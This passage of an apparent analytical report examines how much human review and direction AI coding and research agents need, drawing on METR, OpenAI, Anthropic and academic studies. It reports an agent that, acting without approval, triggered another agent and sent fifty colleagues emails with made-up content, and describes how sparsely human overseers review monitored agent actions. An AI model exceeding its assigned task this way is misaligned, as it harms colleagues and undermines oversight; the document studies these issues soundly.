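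Agents' pull requests got more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. The developer's check counts in full toward handling time, because it still took a person's time. It is less useful as a second opinion, since a developer who misunderstood the problem when writing the request may accept a result with the same misunderstanding.

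*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that even among contributors without special rights in a project, other people reviewed a smaller share of agents' pull requests (63.6%) than of humans' (82.7%). Yet in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and they described much the same range of checks for both. When they are busy, developers may not review code the way they say they do.

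Results also differ on how long reviews take. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in open source are merged faster than people's on average, perhaps because they are smaller and more focused. The 20% delay at the company is based on changes of similar size by the same person, so both results can be right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. At the company, the number of rounds was about the same. None of these studies measured the time people spent reading the code, which is the figure used in the handling-time model.

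### Code that passes tests but not review

In March 2026, METR examined whether automated tests catch everything that matters, which would let people skip review whenever the tests passed. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score AI models' fixes to real software problems. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to judge 296 AI-written pull requests. All the pull requests they reviewed for the main results had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

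The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes the projects had merged years before and accepted 68% of them, so their decisions are inconsistent even for good code. Across all the problems the models attempted, the maintainers' acceptance rates were a third to a half of the test pass rates. After adjusting for the 68% baseline, METR concluded that roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of the rejected changes didn't meet the project's standards for clear code, while others damaged other parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem.

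The length of task that a model can do depends heavily on whether tests or maintainers judge its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about eight minutes when judged by maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are short. Still, they suggest that the model would pass the tests on more than half of half-hour tasks but satisfy maintainers on fewer than half.

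In the earlier two-hour example, with undelegated work and waiting included, an 80% success rate gave a speedup of 2.0. If the 80% measured test passes and half of the passing results failed human review, the success rate would be 40% and the speedup would be 1.1. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that each rejection requires a complete new round of handling. METR gave the models one attempt, without the feedback a human developer would normally get, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. A short comment might be enough to correct poor style.

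The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and estimated how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, which is the kind of data needed to estimate c and r.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have followed, so half is no longer a good estimate of the rejection rate. Newer benchmarks also set a stricter standard. Maintainers choose FrontierCode's problems by hand, as Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains, and the AI has to infer what they want from less detailed instructions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark tests whether a fix is good enough to merge, and a single disqualifying fault reduces an attempt's score to zero.

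### From faster tasks to finished software

Counts of pull requests don't show how much time AI saves a developer on a given task. METR measured that directly in a randomized trial in early 2025. The trial covered 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI for each task, and they took 19% longer when they could. The developers used Cursor and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

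METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original group took 18% less time (uncertainty range 38% less to 9% more), and the new group took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates the speedup at 6% overall, and between 5% and 25% depending on the context.

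METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and the study's pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI would have saved the most time.

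METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the speed and value of their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast, but put the increase in value at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason for the gap is extra work that isn't very important to the project, such as building an interactive dashboard. Even the lower figures may be too high, since developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

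The gap between activity and results is larger still in the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own:

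| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Developers opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, a larger increase than at the company He and colleagues studied, but most of that gain was lost before release. A company that doubles its merged pull requests may therefore not deliver twice as much software.

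Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the pattern to human work that AI doesn't speed up, including review and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines AI output from the previous stage with new human effort. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more AI output can replace very little human effort. In the earlier formula, with a human weight of 0.25, ten times as much AI work would raise output only 1.59-fold, and unlimited AI work would add almost nothing more. This elasticity estimate is more relevant to an integrator than Kwa's because it concerns the human work that follows AI output.

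But the elasticity is an inference from how quickly the gains shrink, and nobody timed the human work at each stage. Gains could also shrink because AI writes more lines for the same feature, or because a project puts more changes into each release instead of releasing more often. If so, the true elasticity could be higher.

Releasing more software doesn't always lead to more use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a moderate increase in new apps overall but no increase in how much people used them during their first three months. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Faster review would not help with either problem.

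### Review of AI research code

AI companies increasingly use AI-written code to build the next models, so a fault that reviewers miss could end up in a model that many people use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked at leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that they were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. Comments per line were far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. This measure would also fall if AI just wrote longer code, but statements from inside the companies suggest that people are reading less. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who says they lose track on some days of what the work has been about.

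They propose that independent auditors select a piece of research, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Between them, those people would need to understand thoroughly how the work was designed and carried out, and know its main findings well. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows. If they failed, they would have to stop that work, and any release that depends on it, until they had corrected the problem.

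The auditors would examine only a sample, so the audits would take little of their time. Researchers would need more time, because they couldn't know in advance which work the auditors would choose and would have to understand all of it to be sure of passing. This would use up some of the hours they now save by approving AI output without reading it closely.

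## How much human direction AI research agents still need

Audits like these would test whether researchers understand work that agents did for them. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on the share of their research that agents do and how often people step in. Neither company limits its agents to short tasks, so the figures reflect how much direction people give when they are free to leave an agent alone for as long as they like.

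### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday there. The average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents working at once at the busiest point of a typical day.

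Yet in OpenAI's September figures, people had stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's November report, *The jagged frontier*, instead estimated how many delegated tasks agents finished with no intervention at all:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

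How often agents succeed without human help depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

"Unaided" means only that nobody intervened between the request and the result. Someone still wrote the request and may have spent an hour reading the result. Both count as handling time, so a 46% success rate doesn't mean that 46% of tasks needed no human work. Any intervention disqualifies a task from counting as unaided, whether it was a one-line reminder to use the other dataset or an afternoon of joint debugging.

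Agents have also replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical questions. An agent that answers immediately saves time for both the colleague who would have helped and the researcher who would have waited, but success rates don't measure these savings.

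### How delegation choices affect the success rates

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. If researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, agents would finish 52% of them unaided at the rates above. If experience then led researchers to delegate four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the rate would rise to 68%, even though the agents had not improved at either kind of task.

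Success rates can also understate how much agents have improved, because people give better agents harder work. A fairer comparison would be to give October's agents a random sample of the requests that researchers made in March, with the code and data as they were then.

In September, OpenAI also left out of the figures every session whose outcome its AI classifier rated as uncertain. A script that crashes is easy to classify, but an analysis that draws the wrong conclusion from correct numbers may be counted as a success, or left out because nobody can yet tell whether it is right. The published rates therefore probably describe work with clear outcomes better than the judgement calls in a research project.

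OpenAI also reports how researchers' contributions were divided among research areas. Contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, partly because OpenAI hired more people and moved others into safety work. The data doesn't separate time spent writing instructions from time spent reviewing results, so it can't be used to estimate c or r.

### Who makes the decisions

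High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents, but this is weak evidence about who plans, because a decision takes up very little text. In the false-answers project, the researcher could have written "the model declines too often, so try a different training change" in one line, while the training script might run to hundreds of lines. Even if an agent had made that decision, planning would have been a tiny part of its output.

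OpenAI's interviews with its staff are more informative. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's strongest models. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

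The largest study of how people and agents divide decisions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers a much broader group of users. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

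A typical session had about four turns. In each, the person wrote a prompt and Claude took around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and wrote about 2,400 words. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes per turn. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when people made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions.

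People who knew the subject well got more work from each prompt. Experts' prompts each led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for novices' prompts. An expert integrator can therefore spread the fixed part of her handling time over more work, though she also has more output to check each time.

Expertise was also associated with better results. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or a committed change. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success in 4% of cases and experts in 15%. Some of the difference may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. Its classifier took into account what people asked Claude to verify, and people who ask for tests also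 leave more evidence that the work succeeded.

The averages weight every decision equally, although some planning decisions, such as whether to run an experiment, matter far more than others, such as which replies count as false. Anthropic also excluded sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial share of activity, so the study probably overstates how much people direct Claude Code overall.

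### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people and software oversee its actions, and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised.

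IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One instance of Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated AI's part in it on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none was fully autonomous.

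Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, but the 26% doesn't measure speedup. If that 26% had taken no human time and nothing else had changed, the speedup would be 1.35 by Amdahl's law. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the other 74%, or lower because supervising Claude takes time. The 26% also understates Claude's share if the weights are the hours people spend now rather than the hours the work would take without AI.

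Claude's ratings of its own part in the work could be too high or too low. Work records and Slack messages include only what people wrote down, and a researcher may not mention the half hour spent rewriting a prompt. Comparing the ratings with task-by-task time logs from a sample of staff would be a useful check.

People examine very little of this activity for safety, according to Anthropic's figures. Software checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. Engineers also review results in their own projects, but human safety review at this rate takes a tiny fraction of the time that checking every short task would require.

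### Activity, self-estimates and progress

Measures of AI's effect on research give very different numbers:

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Text output of the median OpenAI researcher's AI tools, November 2025 to June 2026 | More than 50 |
| Code merged per day by each Anthropic contributor, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Anthropic research staff's median estimate of their own output, March 2026 | About 4 |
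| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve on benchmarks, after October 2025 against before | 1.9 |

The first figure comes from Johnston and colleagues. The rows cover different periods and companies, so the ratio of one to another isn't meaningful. Still, the multiples shrink as the measures get closer to research progress, much as they did between lines of code and software releases.

Running time can understate or overstate how much human work agents have done. If agents work at ten times human speed, 3.1 agent-workdays could amount to 31 days of human work, but agents also repeat failed attempts and explore ideas nobody would have paid a person to try. OpenAI expects the pace of research to lag behind such metrics, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' effort.

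Spending figures have similar problems. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, but part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models or changes in how the agents work. Udinmwen highlights the heaviest users, who used up to $23,000 a day.

Total processor use can also stay nearly the same while the research changes a lot. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the processors allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving other models onto the freed processors, so total use barely changed.

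Code volume has the weaknesses Kwa discussed when he used Anthropic's eightfold figure. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic agrees that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and thinks the true gain is also somewhat below the fourfold estimate from its poll of 130 research staff. Respondents were judging the effect of Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegation is speeding up the company's work, a much safer claim than any particular multiple.

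METR (2026) criticised another survey of Anthropic's staff, from the company's February risk report, for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also noted that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. A researcher who says her output has quadrupled has to estimate how long her work would have taken without AI, including work she would otherwise never have started.

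OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, a question that is easier to relate to a real choice. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer about computing power implies a smaller gain. In Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research, a 1.3-fold increase in staff speed offsets a 30% cut in computing power. Both questions were hypothetical, and few people would find it easy to give up colleagues, so 1.7 may be too low, but it is still far below four.

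In autumn 2026, METR used benchmark results to assess whether Anthropic's models had begun improving faster. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that an index combining benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

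METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate of improvement about 1.7-fold. The comparison period already included some help from AI, so the speedup relative to research without any AI would be larger. However, the index covers well-specified tasks, and models may have improved less at work with vaguer goals.

We can't tell from this result whether the staff's fourfold estimate was right. In Greenblatt's model, where faster staff share a fixed amount of computing power, staff must work about 3.7 times as fast to raise the overall pace of progress 1.7-fold. With the other exponents he considers, the required staff speedup ranges from 2.8-fold to 11-fold. A large gain in staff speed is therefore compatible with a modest gain in progress, and the benchmark data barely narrow the range of possible staff speedups.

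Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the August document put the central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic's estimate is at least close to METR's.

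### If people had to step in after every task

According to Globaia, METR found that the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. So a company can speed up its research considerably while people still direct it. But those people choose when to step in, while someone who keeps tasks short would have to step in on every task.

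The illustrative handling times give an idea of how much agent use would have to fall. A half-hour task takes 16.5 minutes to handle, so an integrator who does nothing else can handle 29 in an eight-hour day. At ten times human speed, the agents would run for less than an hour and a half in total, or 0.18 agent-workdays, about a thirtieth of the 5.7 at OpenAI. Research would slow down far less, because the 29 tasks would have taken the integrator 14.5 hours by hand, so she would still be 1.8 times as fast as without AI.

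How much speed a short-task rule gives up depends on what it takes to rescue an agent that gets stuck. Handling a three-hour task as a single assignment takes 39 minutes, and handling it as six half-hour tasks takes 99. The table applies OpenAI's unaided success rates to the single assignment and assumes, generously, that half-hour tasks always succeed:

| | Ceiling if a stuck agent needs one 12-minute intervention | Ceiling if it needs a full new round of handling each time |
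|---|---|---|
| Three-hour tasks, 23% unaided (March) | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Three-hour tasks, 46% unaided (October) | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Half-hour tasks | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If a short hint is usually enough, the rule removes more than half of the speedup in both months. If each failure means starting again, half-hour tasks would have been faster in March and only slightly slower in October. OpenAI found that many successful tasks involved interventions, which suggests that agents often recover with some help and that the second column is too pessimistic. In either case, the rule reduces the speedup more as agents need less help, because reviewers find nothing to correct in more of the compulsory checks.

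The delay added by handovers also depends on the kind of work. Agents fail to finish most serving-code tasks unaided, so people have to step in anyway and a few more handovers add relatively little. Handovers can add more delay to monitoring, which is useful partly because it covers the hours when nobody is there. Suppose the overnight training run in the false-answers project stops at eight in the evening because of an unfamiliar error. An agent allowed to diagnose the fault, repair it and restart the run could lose only a few minutes. If the researcher must approve the diagnosis before the agent attempts a repair, the run stays stopped until nine the next morning. Even if it then resumes where it stopped, she gets her answer at 4:30 in the afternoon instead of 10:15 in the morning.

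She could avoid part of that delay by writing instructions in advance for the faults she expects. Anthropic has described a compromise for unexpected faults, in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made one decision instead of the three that a strict rule might have required.

### Research outside the AI companies

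Academic scientists seem to keep similar control over their research questions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines more than half a million messages that 1,819 of them sent to ChatGPT. Scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, but when they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, so these data are less informative about running experiments than OpenAI's and Anthropic's are.

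After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, even within the same kind of task. That fits the idea that checking time depends on the difficulty of the work as well as its length. The scientists may also have checked output from the other two thirds, since they could look up a cited paper or repeat a calculation without telling the chatbot.

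Mathematicians have already faced a sudden rise in output. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it. When results depend on one another, one mistake can invalidate everything built on it, so checking late wastes more work than checking early.

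STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, its public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. The programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are another measure of activity and don't show whether the field learned twice as much. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each would have about twice as many papers to read, and half as long for each one unless they spent more time reviewing.

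The committee has limited each author to five submissions, which must be public and under the author's own name. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. An author who left the proof to an AI now has to learn it well enough to present it, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

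## Giving specification, checking and integration to AI

Conference rules like STOC's are meant to ensure that a person understands the work. Where nobody requires that, an integrator can also have AI write specifications, check results and carry them into the next task, which are the jobs that take up her handling time.

In the earlier example, she spent 12 minutes on each task plus nine minutes per hour of task length. Suppose that delegation cuts this to three minutes per task plus a little under two minutes per hour (c = 0.05 and r = 0.03). A two-hour task then takes her less than seven minutes instead of 30. These values are guesses at what successful delegation would achieve:

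| Task length | Ceiling with c = 0.2 and r = 0.15 | Ceiling with c = 0.05 and r = 0.03 | The same, if 10% of the project stays wholly human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1.8 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Two hours | 4.0 | 18.2 | 6.7 |
| Eight hours | 5.7 | 27.6 | 7.5 |

For two-hour tasks, the speedup ceiling rises from 4 to 18, but only to 6.7 if a tenth of the project stays wholly human. Halving the handling time again would raise that 6.7 to 8.0, while halving the undelegated tenth would raise it to 9.8. If that tenth is spent choosing what to investigate, this choice has become the main limit. Task length also matters less than before: eight-hour tasks were about three times as fast as half-hour ones, but are only 1.6 times as fast in the last column.

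If the integrator also has to wait for an AI that works ten times as fast as a person, the 6.7 drops to 4.2.

### Approving a plan instead of writing instructions

An *orchestrator* is an AI model that splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to other model calls and combines the results. Suppose a project needs 50 half-hour tasks, and a person spends 5 of the 12 fixed minutes per task writing the request. Writing all 50 requests takes more than four hours. Reading and correcting an orchestrator's plan might take half an hour.

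*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI research skill, suggests that a capable model can specify experiments well enough for another model to carry out. It splits the work between two agents. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, and the Coder writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. A third model reviews each description before the Coder receives it, and a fourth reviews each report before the Researcher reads it. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that this division held models back compared with letting one agent do everything. People still wrote the instructions for each research problem and the program that scored the answers, and they spent about 30 hours on each problem.

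A plan is shorter than fifty instructions partly because it leaves things out, and the orchestrator fills the gaps with guesses that the integrator may never see. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a small case at Google in which Boonstra asked an agent to create a button for an app and let it act without approval. The agent also clicked the button, which was meant to start another agent that handled email. The request hadn't specified an address to connect to, so the agent connected to an outdated system with no safeguards on email, and fifty colleagues received messages with made-up content. A person would probably have asked before trying the button.

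An orchestrator can also ask a person for help. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the AI runs the project and calls on a person only for judgement, information it lacks or permission. They compared it with an ordinary chatbot that had the same model and tools but left the person in charge. Thirty-two people each spent 15 minutes with each system, half of them planning a trip and half outlining a story. Results were better when the AI led, and people found the work less demanding where AI has the advantage, as in planning a trip under a budget. The model was GPT-4o, which is old, and neither task resembles a research project. Still, the arrangement suits an integrator, because answering a specific question takes less time than searching a plan for gaps. It depends on the AI recognising what it doesn't know, which the agent with the button failed to do.

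### Notes between tasks, and a million small steps

A person who integrates short tasks remembers the results of earlier ones. Without that person, each model call has to get this knowledge from a handoff note. In *TasteVal* the note is the Coder's report, and another model, the Liaison, can read the Coder's full record and answer questions about its progress. This helps because a note's writer can't foresee everything the next reader will need. Notes also go out of date. Boonstra describes an agent that worked from the previous day's copy of a project and wrote code calling a function that no longer existed, because a colleague had since changed a name.

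*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of dividing work into short tasks linked by short notes. Its system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position for the next call.

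A model that made one mistake in a thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. If each vote is right with probability p, and wrong votes all go to the same alternative, then

probability of accepting the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, MAKER would solve the whole puzzle without error about 35% of the time with a required lead of two votes, and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs few extra votes per move. MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since a model tends to produce both when its reasoning has gone wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and a lead of three, it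 made every move correctly.

Voting works best on very short tasks, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, which becomes unlikely when each contains thousands of moves. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each call 5,000 moves at the same error rate would take about a hundred times as much computing.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. One written strategy specifies all million steps, so no person or orchestrator has to write new instructions. Every step has one right answer, and a program can tell whether two answers agree. The position of the disks contains everything about the past that affects the next move, so it works as a complete handoff note. In the false-answers project, a table of correct, false and declined answers doesn't contain everything the next experiment depends on, such as why the researcher rejected an earlier version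 of the script. Two sensible proposals for that experiment would also rarely match word for word.

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could make one. They also tried a version in which agents split a problem in two, other agents voted on how to split it, and the process repeated until the pieces were simple. They call the results promising, but they tried this only on multiplying large numbers, which is much easier to split up than a research problem.

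### Checks that a computer can run

If a program can check the result, the integrator's checking time may hardly grow with the amount of work. In the false-answers project, a few lines of code could confirm that no test question appears in the training data and that the two training runs have identical settings apart from the added examples. The integrator would write or approve those tests once and reuse them for every later run. This adds a little work at the start but reduces r, the part of handling that grows with the output.

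The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs can be checked step by step by a small program called the kernel. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours. A day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct.

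The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof had to meet. First, the formal statement of the hypothesis had to be right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. Second, the code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. Third, the code had to prove that exact statement and not a similar one, so two independent programs compared the statement it proved with the one in Mathlib. Fourth, the proof had to be valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

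People needed to read very little of the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the five theorems that the 175,187 files prove and explains why they match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and its generalisation. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code to help run the checks, as Rubinstein did, and one of the independent checking programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Using Claude to help check a proof by Claude matters little here, because the checking programs determine whether the proof is valid and anyone can rerun them.

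Liang had allowed for formal proofs as an exception, since checking them doesn't grow with the task, but other human work remained. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine, as cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Integration is also far from finished. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still took the central inequality from the Lean code without proving it. Mathematicians who only need the hypothesis to be true can use it immediately, but they have to understand the method before applying it to another problem.

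Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone proved it, but newer or less famous results may have no formal statement that experts have examined. Somebody then has to check that a paper's code proves what the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, examines OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. In many cases nobody had yet systematically done the tests needed to interpret that code. TheHigherGeometer (2026), on Mastodon, quotes the post's finding that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems,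 but a reader who saw only that it had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

In Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, people decide which mathematics to formalise, AI writes and reviews the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation with AI's help, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. For example, a poorly chosen definition in a shared library can affect everything that people later build on it.

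Proof is harder to apply to ordinary software because proofs rarely describe the code that people run. For Cedar, a language that controls who may access what, Amazon's engineers wrote a model in Lean and proved that it has certain security properties. They then test whether the production code behaves like the model. The proof covers every case in the model, but the tests try only some cases, so the production code could still behave differently in the rest. AI experiments have a further gap, since no proof about a training script can establish that 1,000 factual questions are a good measure of honesty.

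### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read work that programs can't test, such as a paper's argument or a program's design. They are also fast. Around the time Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

At the company that set out to double its output, AI came to review most pull requests, but there is no comparison of what people and AI caught. Anthropic has published one figure of this kind. Its automated reviewer, run on old code changes, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so an AI reviewer adds something to human review. The figure doesn't show what would happen if AI replaced human review, because the sample contains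 none of the bugs that people had caught. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and each one takes somebody's time.

The largest study of AI review in open source covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects, up to February 2026. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, compared three periods in each project: before AI reviewers, with models that only comment on the code, and with agents that can also look up the rest of the project and run tools. They measured the days from opening a pull request to the decision, per thousand lines of code:

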